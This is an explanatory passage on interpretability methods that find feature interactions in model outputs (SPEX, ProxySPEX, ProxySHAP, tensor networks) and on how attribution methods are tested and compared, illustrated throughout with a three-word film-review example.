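F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ (−1)^|S∩T| · v(S).

This is the average of the output over all masks, with the output's sign flipped for masks that keep an odd number of the features in T. In the film review, the average is −0.5 for the empty set, −1 for "not", 0 for "bad" and +1.5 for the pair.

Butler and colleagues also asked whether strong interactions are hierarchical, meaning that their subsets are strong too. If they are, a search can start with small sets and build on the strong ones. For each of the k strongest interactions, they removed one feature at a time and checked whether the smaller set was also among the k strongest. On 20 samples from the two tasks, an average of more than 80 percent of these smaller sets were among the k strongest, for every k they tried.

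This figure makes the hierarchy look somewhat stronger than it is. The empty set automatically scores 1, and so does each individual feature if the empty set is on the list. The film review has three nonzero Fourier coefficients, for the empty set, "not" and the pair. The first two score 1, and the pair scores ½ because "bad" is missing. The average is therefore 83 percent, even though the only interaction between two words is missing half its subsets. The automatic scores matter less when most of the interactions on the list involve several features. DistilBERT and CLIP are also small models that don't generate text, so the result may not extend to chatbots.

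### From sparse to meaningful

Whether a function is sparse depends on how we write it down. The table gives the number of nonzero coefficients for three functions of ten features, excluding the coefficient for the empty set.

| Function | Möbius | Fourier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if all ten features are present, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1,023 |
| 1 if at least one feature is present, otherwise 0 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
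| +1 if an odd number of features is present, otherwise −1 | 1,023 | 1 |

A single OR interaction describes the second function. Each function is simple in one form but complicated in another, so sparsity partly reflects how well the chosen terms match the function.

The baseline matters in the same way. The product x₁x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1) has one nonzero Möbius coefficient if the baseline is zero for every feature. If the baseline is ½ for every feature, all eight coefficients equal 1/8. Ren and colleagues note that their group has used sparsity to choose the baseline. This is a sensible way to get a short explanation, but it makes the sparsity found afterwards unsurprising.

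How we group features can also change the result. If we treat "not bad" as one feature, the film review has a single coefficient of +2. On images of handwritten digits, Ren and colleagues found that interactions stayed sparse when they enlarged the image parts from 3×3 to 7×7 pixels. But people had chosen where to place those parts, and when features are already meaningful, combinations of them will often look meaningful too.

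Even a sparse description that survives such changes describes only how the output responds to masking. A program that computes the film review's score by adding its three coefficients would have the same interactions as one that looks the score up in an eight-row table. In their 2024 paper, Ren and colleagues accept that a network need not contain a neuron for an AND relationship, and they warn that a surrogate can match a network's outputs without using the same inference patterns. They believe their interactions avoid this problem because they are sparse, match all masked outputs, and recur with consistent signs. But these properties all concern outputs, so the two programs would share them.

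Li and Zhang also concede that it is hard to call interactions an essential explanation of a network. Researchers have to examine a network's internal activity to learn whether it represents "not bad" as a unit. Zhou and colleagues did this kind of analysis and found a representation of "not gas" in two language models.

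## Finding interactions among hundreds of inputs

Even if a few interactions account for most of a network's output, an explanation method still has to find them. The number of sets with up to k features grows roughly as nᵏ, where n is the number of features. With 20 features, there are 1,350 sets of one, two or three. With a 500-word film review, where each word is a feature, there are more than 20 million, or about 2.6 billion if sets of four are included.

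### Scoring every set

SHAP-IQ, introduced in 2023, estimates interaction scores by using every run of the model for every set. It draws random masks T and estimates the score of a set S as the average of

v(T) · (−1)^(|S| − |S∩T|) · p / P(T).

Here P(T) is the probability of drawing the mask, and p is the weight the chosen interaction index gives it. The sign is the one v(T) has in the discrete derivative of S.

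Suppose we estimate the Shapley interaction index of "not" and "bad" in "not bad film" by running the model on random sets of words, choosing the number of words at random and then a random set of that size. A run on the full phrase contributes 4 and a run on "bad film" contributes 18. The contributions average 6, which is the correct score, but their standard deviation is about 6.3, so the standard error after 100 runs is still 0.6.

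This noise makes searching millions of sets unreliable. Even if no three words in the 500-word review interacted, the highest of the 20 million estimated scores would probably be more than five standard errors above zero. Regression methods such as KernelSHAP-IQ are more accurate, but they fit a separate term for every set, so an ordinary regression on all sets of up to three words would need at least 20 million runs.

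Kang and colleagues say these methods are practical up to about 20 features. The limit depends on the order of the interactions, since they computed all pairs for inputs with up to 63 features in their own experiments. Thies and colleagues later found KernelSHAP-IQ the most accurate method for pairs on some tables with 33 to 36 columns, given enough runs. For hundreds of features, a method has to avoid listing the sets.

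### The Fourier form of the output

The methods SPEX and ProxySPEX search for Fourier coefficients instead of Möbius coefficients. The output on any masked input is a sum of these coefficients with different signs:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| · F(T), where the sum covers all sets T.

In the film review, the coefficients are −0.5 for the empty set, −1 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 1.5 for the pair. If only "not" is present, the terms for "not" and the pair change sign, so the output is −0.5 + 1 − 1.5 = −1, as in the table.

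The Fourier terms are orthogonal, meaning the product of any two different terms averages to zero over all masks. The variance of the outputs is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the empty set's. For the film review this is 1² + 1.5² = 3.25. A linear surrogate can reproduce only the part due to single words, so its R² is 1/3.25 ≈ 0.31. Adding the pair's term raises it to 1. In general, omitting a term from a surrogate reduces the variance it explains by exactly the square of that term's coefficient.

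Orthogonality also limits the effect of noise. Each Fourier coefficient is an average of all 2ⁿ outputs, with some signs reversed. With ten features, independent noise in the outputs shrinks to 1/32 of its size in each Fourier coefficient, but grows 32-fold in the Möbius coefficient of all ten. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm of theirs, which searched for Möbius coefficients, failed in practice for this reason.

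A user can convert the Fourier coefficients into other scores after the search. The Möbius coefficient of S is

a(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ F(T), where the sum covers all sets T that contain S.

This gives −2 · (−1 + 1.5) = −1 for "not", −2 · (0 + 1.5) = −3 for "bad" and 4 · 1.5 = 6 for the pair. Shapley values and the other interaction indices have similar formulas.

### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

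SPEX chooses its masks so that many coefficients collect in a few bins. In the three-word example, the model outputs 0 with no words and −3 with "bad" alone. These two runs sort all eight coefficients into two bins. Half the sum of the outputs, −1.5, is the total of all coefficients for sets without "bad", and half their difference, 1.5, is the total for sets with "bad".

SPEX repeats the runs with a shift to learn which sets are in a bin. A shift switches certain features in every mask, removing those that were kept and keeping those that were removed. This reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set contains an odd number of the switched features.

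| Masks | Sets without "bad" | Sets with "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| no words; "bad" | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| the same, with "not" switched | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| the same, with "film" switched | −1.5 | 1.5 |

In the last column, switching "not" reverses the sign and switching "film" has no effect. If this bin contains only one large coefficient, its set must contain "bad" and "not" but not "film", and its value is 1.5. In the other bin, switching "not" changes both the sign and the size of the total, so the bin must contain more than one coefficient. They are −0.5 for the empty set and −1 for "not".

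A second grouping separates them. Running the model once with no words and once with only "not" gives a total of 0.5 for sets that contain "not". Subtracting the known 1.5 for the pair leaves −1, the coefficient of "not". SPEX uses three groupings with randomly chosen masks and repeats this subtraction, removing each coefficient it finds from every bin that contains it, which often leaves another coefficient alone in its bin. With 256 bins per grouping and a few dozen large coefficients, many are alone from the start. If there were thousands, almost every bin would contain several.

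Switching one feature at a time would take 1,000 shifts for 1,000 features. SPEX needs only 55, because it switches groups of features chosen using an error-correcting code. Such codes protect messages by adding check digits, each of which records whether a certain group of digits contains an odd number of ones. Similarly, the sign in a bin changes when the switched group contains an odd number of features from the unknown set. SPEX gives the decoder these results as check digits, along with a message of all zeros. The decoder looks for the few digits it must change to make the message match the check digits, and those digits correspond to the features in the set.

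With the settings Kang and colleagues used, the decoder is guaranteed to correct up to five errors. Each feature in a set counts as an error, and so does each check digit that noise makes wrong, so the method is certain to find a set only if these total at most five. In practice, the decoder also uses how clear each sign is, which sometimes lets it correct more.

### Experiments with SPEX

SPEX needs about 31,000 runs for an input with 100 features and 43,000 for one with 1,000. The number of runs grows slowly with the length of the input, but for inputs with fewer than 15 features it exceeds the number of possible masks, so one could run the model on every mask instead. A setting with 16 bins per grouping cuts the number of runs by a factor of 16 but loses some accuracy.

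Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. In the first, DistilBERT scored the sentiment of film reviews. In the other two, a small Llama model answered questions from HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the features were sentences. DROP questions require steps such as counting or adding numbers from a paragraph, and the features were words. The table gives the average R² on 10,000 new random masks per input. The last column shows the best method that fits every set of features up to some order, where such a method was feasible.

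| Task and number of features | SPEX | Best linear surrogate | Best method that fits every set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 (order 3) |
| Sentiment, 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | – |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 (order 3) |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 (order 2) |
| DROP, 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | – |

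SPEX beat the linear surrogates at every input length. Fitting every set was sometimes slightly better where it was possible, but SPEX also works on longer inputs. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, it found about 82 coefficients on average. On DROP, it left about half the variance unexplained.

People have marked the sentences needed to answer each HotpotQA question. SPEX's ten strongest interactions included a larger share of these sentences than those of third-order methods, and SPEX needed fewer runs. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-sentence interaction contained exactly the three marked sentences. This is encouraging, although the marks show which sentences a person needs, and a model can reach the right answer in another way.

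In another experiment, Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem, a moral puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley, so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track. Pulling the lever was therefore pointless and, according to the text, might cause physical strain because "you haven't yet stretched". GPT-4o mini still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1 percent of the time. SPEX found a strong negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both mentions of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was answering the original puzzle.

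A small Llama model answered correctly only 11.8 percent of the time. SPEX found that many words in the sentence about stretching made the correct answer less likely. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8 percent, even though the sentence gives a reason not to pull the lever. This test is more convincing than the explanation for GPT-4o mini because it confirmed the effect by changing the text.

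### ProxySPEX

SPEX fixes all its masks in advance and uses only the assumption that few coefficients are large. ProxySPEX adds the assumption that strong interactions have strong subsets, which Butler and colleagues observed in two small models. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on random masks that keep each feature with a probability of one half.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are decision trees that the algorithm adds one at a time, each correcting the errors of the previous ones.
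3. Compute the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest.
4. Fit these coefficients again to the model's outputs, if cross-validation shows that this reduces the error.

The trees serve as a proxy, a cheap imitation of the network. Computing their coefficients requires no further runs of the network. Starting at the leaves, the algorithm combines the two branches at each split. If a coefficient is L in the branch without the feature and R in the branch with it, the combined tree has

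- (L + R)/2 for the same set, and
- (L − R)/2 for the set with the feature added.

A tree for the film review can split on "not" first and on "bad" second. Without "not", the outputs are 0 and −3, so the coefficients are −1.5 for the empty set and 1.5 for "bad". With "not", the outputs are −1 and 2, so the coefficients are 0.5 and −1.5. Averaging the two branches' coefficients gives −0.5 for the empty set and 0 for "bad". Taking half their difference gives (−1.5 − 0.5)/2 = −1 for "not" and (1.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1.5 for the pair.

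Hierarchy matters because a tree chooses the split that reduces the error most. "Bad" has no effect on average, so the tree splits on "not" first, after which the effect of "bad" becomes visible. If the output is instead +1 when both or neither of two words are present and −1 otherwise, splitting on either word leaves an average of 0 on both sides. Neither split then reduces the error more than a split on any of hundreds of irrelevant words. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that the trees did poorly in a simulation with ten interactions among five features each and no smaller ones. SPEX doesn't rely on smaller interactions to find larger ones.

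In their main comparison, Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n·log₂(n) masks for n features, or about 1,300 to 5,300 masks for 100 features. The inputs were film reviews, HotpotQA and DROP questions, and images with captions, with 60 to 512 features each. ProxySPEX's explanations were about 15 to 25 percent more faithful than linear surrogates fitted with the lasso, and they kept improving with more masks after the lasso's had stopped. SPEX was competitive with the lasso only when it used the larger numbers of masks.

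On the reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX matched the R² of SPEX with about a tenth as many runs. It was only about three times faster on the reviews and five times faster on the images, because fitting the trees takes time and the two models run quickly. With a large language model, running the model takes most of the time, so the speedup should be closer to tenfold.

An explanation with interactions can also help to choose which features to remove together. With a linear surrogate, the choice is the features with the largest coefficients, but removing two features that each look unimportant can change the output, as with the two dogs in one photograph. Butler and colleagues use integer programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the best set under the surrogate with interactions. Removing these features changed the output over 20 percent more than removing those selected with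 the lasso.

### Attention heads and training images

The features can also be parts of the model itself. In one case study, Butler and colleagues looked for interactions among attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one word to another. They took three layers of Llama-3.1-8B at a time, which gave 96 heads. For each of 5,000 random sets of heads, they set the outputs of the other heads in these layers to zero and measured the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. The measurements took about 1.7 seconds each, or roughly two and a half hours in total.

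They then used the surrogate to decide which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, models that kept the heads chosen by ProxySPEX were more accurate than models that kept the heads chosen by the lasso or the best of 5,000 random sets. This held for early, middle and late layers and at all three numbers of heads they tried. The test set is small, though, so a single question changes the accuracy by almost one percentage point. Interactions accounted for more of the surrogate in later layers, especially interactions within a layer.

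The other case study treats the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, as features. v(S) is how much higher a network trained only on the images in S scores the correct class of a test image than the highest-scoring wrong class. Each value requires training a new network, so Butler and colleagues used the results of 300,000 networks that other researchers had already trained, each on half the images.

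For 60 test images, Butler and colleagues looked for pairs of training images that were redundant, such as near-duplicates, and for pairs that helped more together than separately. The redundant pairs they show look alike, but there are more than a billion possible pairs, and plausible examples don't establish that removing a particular pair would have the predicted effect. They call their rule for finding helpful pairs a heuristic and point out that in one case it selected redundant bird pictures.

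### ProxySHAP and the correction for the proxy's error

ProxySPEX scores interactions in the trees rather than in the network, so its scores are wrong wherever the two differ. ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues introduced in May 2026, extends the regression adjustment from single features to interactions. It computes the trees' interaction scores exactly, then uses SHAP-IQ's sampling formula to estimate the correction for the trees' error.

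The exact computation treats each leaf of a tree separately. Each of the four leaves in the tree above contributes its output to the pair "not bad", with the sign reversed if exactly one of the two words is present. The contributions are 0 for neither word, 1 for "not" alone, 3 for "bad" alone and 2 for both, which add up to 6. "Film" doesn't appear in the tree, so every interaction with it is zero. For a larger tree, the algorithm passes through the leaves once for each set, while the number of Fourier coefficients can grow as 4 to the power of the tree's depth. In most tests this was between 2 and more than 10,000 times faster than ProxySPEX's method.

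The correction is less reliable for interactions than for single features. Thies and colleagues prove that the variance of the sampling formula for a set of k features, where k is at least 2, is at most of the order

M² · n^(k−1) / m,

where M is again the function's largest absolute value and m the number of masks. With 100 features, the factor n^(k−1) is 100 for pairs and 10,000 for triples. A small error in the trees can therefore turn into a large error in the correction. As with single features, the proof doesn't strictly apply, because the method uses the same masks for the trees and the correction, but using separate masks gave worse results.

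On 32 tables from a public benchmark, the correction improved pair scores for up to 90 features when there were many masks. It made triple scores worse beyond about 30 features, even with many masks. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when m is much larger than n^(k−1). With hundreds of features, the method is therefore usually run without the correction, so any errors in the trees remain.

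Thies and colleagues measured how far each method's estimated interactions were from the true ones on 54 datasets. ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error, often by orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ had the lowest error for pairs on some tables with about 35 features when the number of runs was large.

The comparison favours ProxySHAP in two ways. The models for most of the larger tables, including all those with more than 1,000 columns, were boosted trees, which a tree proxy can easily imitate. ProxySPEX also had to use the same default trees as ProxySHAP, although its inventors tune the trees for each input. Thies and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and report that ProxySHAP kept its advantage on other models, including language and image networks, but the inputs to those models were much smaller.

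In one of these tests, the methods explained how well CLIP, a network that compares images with text, matched 200 images to their captions. The inputs had about 60 to 72 features. ProxySHAP without the correction gave better explanations than ProxySPEX and an earlier regression method. The correction didn't improve them, and computing it took about ten times as long.

### Tensor networks as surrogates

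TN-SHAP (2026) uses a tensor network as the surrogate. In its simplest form, a tensor network assigns each feature two small matrices, one for when the feature is present and one for when it is absent, and multiplies one matrix from each pair to get the output. For the film review, "not" can have the row (1, 1) when present and (1, 0) when absent. "Bad" can have the column (−3, 5) when present and (0, −1) when absent. "Film" can have the number 1 in both cases. For "not bad film", the product is 1·(−3) + 1·5 = 2, and the other combinations also give the outputs in the table.

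This form makes Shapley values easy to compute. We replace each feature's matrices with a mixture that puts weight t on "present" and 1 − t on "absent". The product is the average output when each feature is present with probability t. Adding "not" changes this average by 6t − 1, and adding "bad" changes it by 6t − 3. Averaging these changes over all t from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley values, 2 and 0. For n features, about n/2 values of t are enough for an exact result, without running the network again. The same procedure gives interaction scores for pairs and larger sets.

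A tensor network assumes that small matrices are enough to represent the function, but the interactions don't have to be few or hierarchical. For ten features, the functions "all present", "at least one present" and "an odd number present" need matrices of at most 2×2, although each is complicated in Fourier form, Möbius form or both. But the size can depend on the order of the features. Suppose twenty features form ten pairs, and the output is a product of ten factors, one for each pair, which equal 2 if both features are present and 1 otherwise. If paired features are neighbours in the chain, 2×2 matrices are enough, but if the first ten features are paired with the last ten, the matrices in the middle need 1,024 rows or columns.

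| Method | Assumption about the output | Example it handles poorly |
|---|---|---|
| SPEX | a few large Fourier coefficients, for sets of up to about five features | one interaction among ten features |
| ProxySPEX | large interactions have large subsets | an interaction between two words that have no effect on average |
| ProxySHAP | trees fit the outputs well, or there are enough masks for the correction | the same, with hundreds of features |
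| Tensor network | small matrices can represent the output | many separate pairs that are far apart in the chain |

### When the search fails

A low R² on new masks is the clearest warning that the list of interactions may be incomplete. For SPEX on long DROP questions, R² was 0.48. By the rule for squared coefficients, the unexplained 52 percent of the variance could come from thousands of tiny interactions or from one interaction stronger than any on the list, and R² alone can't distinguish the two cases. Butler and colleagues also warn that if the trees fit badly, the interactions they contain may not represent the model's reasoning.

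A surrogate with a high R² on test masks can still be wrong about the complete text, which is the input the user wants to explain. When each of 500 words is kept with probability one half, nearly all masks keep between 215 and 285 words, far fewer than the complete text. An interaction that needs 30 particular words at once would appear in about one mask in a billion, so the surrogate would miss it and the test masks wouldn't reveal the error. ProxySHAP reduces this problem by choosing the number of kept features uniformly, so some of its masks are nearly complete.

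The number of runs limits all these methods when the model is slow. The ProxySPEX experiments use at most 16,384 runs for a text of 256 words. At one second per run, one explanation would take over four and a half hours, unless many runs can be done in parallel. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' linear surrogate for sentences needed as few as 32 runs. With so few runs, a user can often do better by first grouping words into sentences or paragraphs, although this hides any interaction within a group.

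Even a correct list of interactions can be hard to read. Few people would read the 200 or so Fourier coefficients that ProxySPEX needs for a long review. Each coefficient is also less intuitive than it looks. For example, the coefficient of 1.5 for "not" and "bad" raises the output when both words are present or both are absent. Möbius coefficients are easier to interpret, but converting to them can make the list much longer, because one Fourier coefficient for five words contributes to the Möbius coefficients of all 32 subsets of those words. Kang and colleagues concede that reading interactions by hand is slow and that the methods need better ways to display them.

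## How the methods compare in tests

Researchers test explanations by removing the highest-scoring features, retraining the model without them, or using the scores to predict the model's outputs on newly masked inputs. They also compare scores with a known answer, change units inside the network, and watch what people do with an explanation. Each test's design favors some methods, so two tests that both look fair can rank the same methods in opposite orders.

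### Removing features and predicting outputs

Deletion and insertion curves need only the model and a ranking of the features. Arras and colleagues suggest comparing each curve with two others, one for a random order and one for the best order found by exhaustive search. "Not bad film" has only three words, so we can try all six orders. If we delete "not", then "film", then "bad", the outputs are −3, −3 and 0, the lowest total of any order. If we start from an empty input and insert "not", then "bad", then "film", the outputs are −1, 2 and 2, the highest total. The best deletion order therefore ranks "film" above "bad" and the best insertion order ranks it below "bad", although "film" never changes the output.

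Occlusion has an advantage in deletion tests because it scores each word by the effect of deleting that word alone, which is what the first step of the test measures. If the test removes words in the same way, no other method can pick a better first word. RISE has a similar advantage when the test blacks out pixels.

Remove and Retrain (ROAR) avoids testing a model on inputs unlike its training data. It replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every training image with an average colour, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy falls compared with removing random pixels. But the new model may work differently from the one the scores were meant to explain. Suppose a third sensor always shows the same reading as the second, and the original model uses only the first two. Removing the second sensor would ruin the original model's predictions, but a retrained model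 could use the third instead and lose no accuracy. ROAR therefore favours methods that credit every feature related to the target, including features the original model did not use.

The third test uses an explanation to predict the model's outputs on masks not used to compute it. This favours surrogates, especially when the new masks come from the same distribution as the old ones. For the film review, the linear surrogate and the Shapley values give the words the same scores of 2, 0 and 0. The surrogate starts from −1.5 and has an R² of 0.31. The Shapley values start from 0 and have an R² of −0.38, which is worse than predicting the average output every time. The R² values differ only because of the starting values, which most users never look at.

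Even a perfect R² would show only that an explanation describes the model's function. Haufe and colleagues argue that this is not enough for correcting data, making scientific discoveries or choosing what to change in the real world, because these require knowing how the data arose.

### Known answers in CLEVR-XAI

Researchers can also construct data in which the location of the evidence is known, as XAI-TRIS does with tetrominoes. Arras and colleagues built a more realistic benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, from 10,000 computer-generated scenes. Each scene contains 3 to 10 solid shapes on a plain grey surface, and the network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" A correct explanation should highlight the sphere. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 harder ones that involve comparisons, counting or positions.

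Arras and colleagues used two measures on the 98 percent of simple questions that the network answered correctly. Mass accuracy is the share of the total score that lies on the target object. Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels in the object. The table shows the averages for these questions.

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy, large objects |
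|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| DeConvNet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

LRP's lead over the gradient was much smaller for large objects. The methods ranked in largely the same order on the harder questions, and LRP's mass accuracy was still 0.82 under the strictest definition of the target. Integrated Gradients placed 97 percent of its total score on objects, so when it missed the target, it usually highlighted another object.

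These are best-case results, because Arras and colleagues tried several versions of each method and reported the one that scored highest on the simple questions. With a black baseline, a common choice, Integrated Gradients scored only 0.27 on both measures. SmoothGrad did best with 300 noisy copies and little noise, and its mass accuracy would have been at least 0.10 lower at the recommended settings. The researchers also chose the best way to combine the three colour channels. For mass accuracy this usually involved squaring the scores, which makes a map look more focused. For example, if the channel scores total 3 on an object pixel and 1 on a background pixel, squaring those totals raises the mass accuracy from 0.75 to 0.9.

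The ranking contradicts the results of several earlier tests. Guided Backpropagation fails the randomisation tests but does fairly well here, while Grad-CAM passes them but comes last here. Arras and colleagues also cite a ROAR study in which Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random scores. They attribute the disagreement to the earlier tests changing the model or the data. They also note that their network has only 12 layers, so the loss of influence from later layers may matter less.

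The question may explain part of the conflict. In an ordinary image classifier, most layers compute the same values whichever class the user asks about. In this network, the question enters after the convolutional layers and affects which later units are active. A backward method can then find the right object by following active units, even if it handles their weights badly. Like XAI-TRIS, CLEVR-XAI can't show that a method's explanations depend on the network.

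Arras and colleagues mostly left out methods that use random samples, including LIME, RISE and SHAP. We therefore can't tell from their benchmark whether LRP finds objects better than methods that need only a model's outputs.

### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared LIME and KernelSHAP with four gradient methods. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists paid attention to the top features, their order and their signs, and most thought the sizes of the scores were not comparable between methods.

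The researchers turned these answers into six measures, four of which concern the k features with the largest absolute scores:

- Feature agreement is the share of these features that both lists contain.
- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires both.

The other two, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare the order of any features the user selects.

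For "not bad film", deleting each word gives scores of +5, +3 and 0, while showing each word alone gives −1, −3 and 0. With k = 2, feature agreement is 1 because both lists contain "not" and "bad". Rank agreement and sign agreement are both 0 because the methods put those two words in opposite order and give them opposite signs. Reporting only feature agreement would hide these differences.

Krishna and colleagues tested the methods on news articles, photographs and two tables of data. They used enough samples for each method's scores to settle, so the disagreements between methods weren't mainly sampling noise. On COMPAS, a table with seven features about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. The gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated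 Gradients, but the two groups disagreed with each other. We would expect this because the first group measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution.

Feature agreement on COMPAS looked better, but the researchers compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, so the measure can't fall below 0.6. For news articles, where the features were words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

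On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The first pair scored whole regions and the second scored single pixels, so the difference reflects the choice of features as much as the methods.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds a penalty for disagreement between explanation methods to the training objective, so that developers can choose how much disagreement to allow. More agreement would be convenient, but it doesn't make an explanation right. For example, with a baseline of zero, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all return (3, −2) for the two sensors, so all three give credit to the suppressor.

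### Interventions inside a language model

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) directly tests whether agreement between methods is a sign of accuracy. It uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of directions, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers call these directions SAE features and hope that each represents one concept. The study's SAE has 32,768 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model.

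The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a probe to predict from the SAE features whether a film review is positive. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network.
2. Explain the probe's predictions with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, and average each feature's scores over many reviews.
3. Change one SAE feature at a time inside GPT-2, either by setting it to zero (ablation) or by increasing it (steering). Record how the change affects the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

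If the scores identify the features that matter for GPT-2's output, they should match the measured effects. The table shows rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects of steering across 116 features. Only correlations of 0.26 or more stayed significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, all three methods | 0.26 | −0.05 |
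| Linear probe, its weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Network probe, SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Network probe, Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Network probe, gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

For the network probe, the three methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than with the measured effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods can't replace an intervention.

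That conclusion is sound, but the low correlations don't show that SHAP explained the probes badly. Its scores for the linear probe were exact. The scores describe the probe, while the interventions test GPT-2 itself, and a probe can rely on an SAE feature that GPT-2 doesn't use to choose between the two words.

The result for direction also has a simpler cause. For the linear probe, a feature's average score is its weight multiplied by the difference between two averages, one over the 2,000 reviews being explained and one over 100 background reviews. Both samples come from the same collection, so the difference and its sign are largely due to chance. This would explain why the weights predicted direction much better than the averaged scores. Scores for individual reviews avoid this problem, but among active features their correlations with direction were still only 0.14 and 0.09 for the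 two probes.

In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited 100 sentences in each of two ways. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, the scores separated the SAE features that had changed from random ones with an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.52. They suspect that deleting a word changes many features slightly.

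The effects of SAE features can also depend on one another. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed random sets of the 16 most active features in three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted surrogates to 256 sets per prompt and tested them on 128 others. Adding terms for pairs improved the predicted ranking of the new sets in all 18 combinations of model and task, but the average rank correlation rose only from 0.978 to 0.996. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the linear surrogate typically left 2 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 69 percent for the film review.

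Pairwise interactions mattered more when Ma and colleagues combined steering directions on questions from a difficult knowledge test. Including them raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78. A linear explanation may therefore be enough for some internal features and tasks, and a user can check by measuring how much variance it leaves unexplained.

### What scores can reveal about a model

Many users want to know what would happen if a feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can't guarantee a better answer than guessing. Linear here means that if a model adds up one function per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

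For example, suppose two models each take one feature, x, with an input of x = 1 and a baseline of x = 0. The first model returns x. The second rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.75 and then falls with a slope of −2. Both return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires the feature's score to be 1 in both, even though increasing x from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

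Suppose a user must decide from the score whether the output rises or falls. If a score of 1 leads the user to answer "rises" with probability p, the answer is right with probability p for the first model and 1 − p for the second. The theorem extends this argument to any two kinds of behaviour the user wants to tell apart:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the lowest over all models with the second. A coin flip gives ½ for each, and no rule based on the scores can do better than a coin flip on this measure.

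The theorem has two main conditions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and the model must come from a class flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way farther away, as ReLU networks can. The theorem doesn't apply if the user knows the model is linear. The gradient is not a complete method, and it answers correctly for small enough changes.

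The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often SHAP misleads people about real models. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied models of the form axⁿ − x at the input 1, with the coefficient a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For some baselines, the score had the wrong sign for 25 to 50 percent of the models.

They then trained neural networks on eight real datasets and used each method to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did better on simple tables, but no method did well on images. The changes tested were at most 10 percent of a feature's range, which favours local methods, since SHAP compares the input with an average over the data.

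For questions this specific, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model itself. A rejected loan applicant who wonders about income can keep everything else fixed and try 20 different incomes. Doing this for 20 features takes 400 runs, fewer than many explanation methods need. The researchers also computed the correct answers in their experiments this way, so the method could hardly have failed there. However, it covers only the changes someone thinks of trying. Testing "not" and "bad" one at a time would show that each matters in the full phrase, but not that "bad" is negative by itself.

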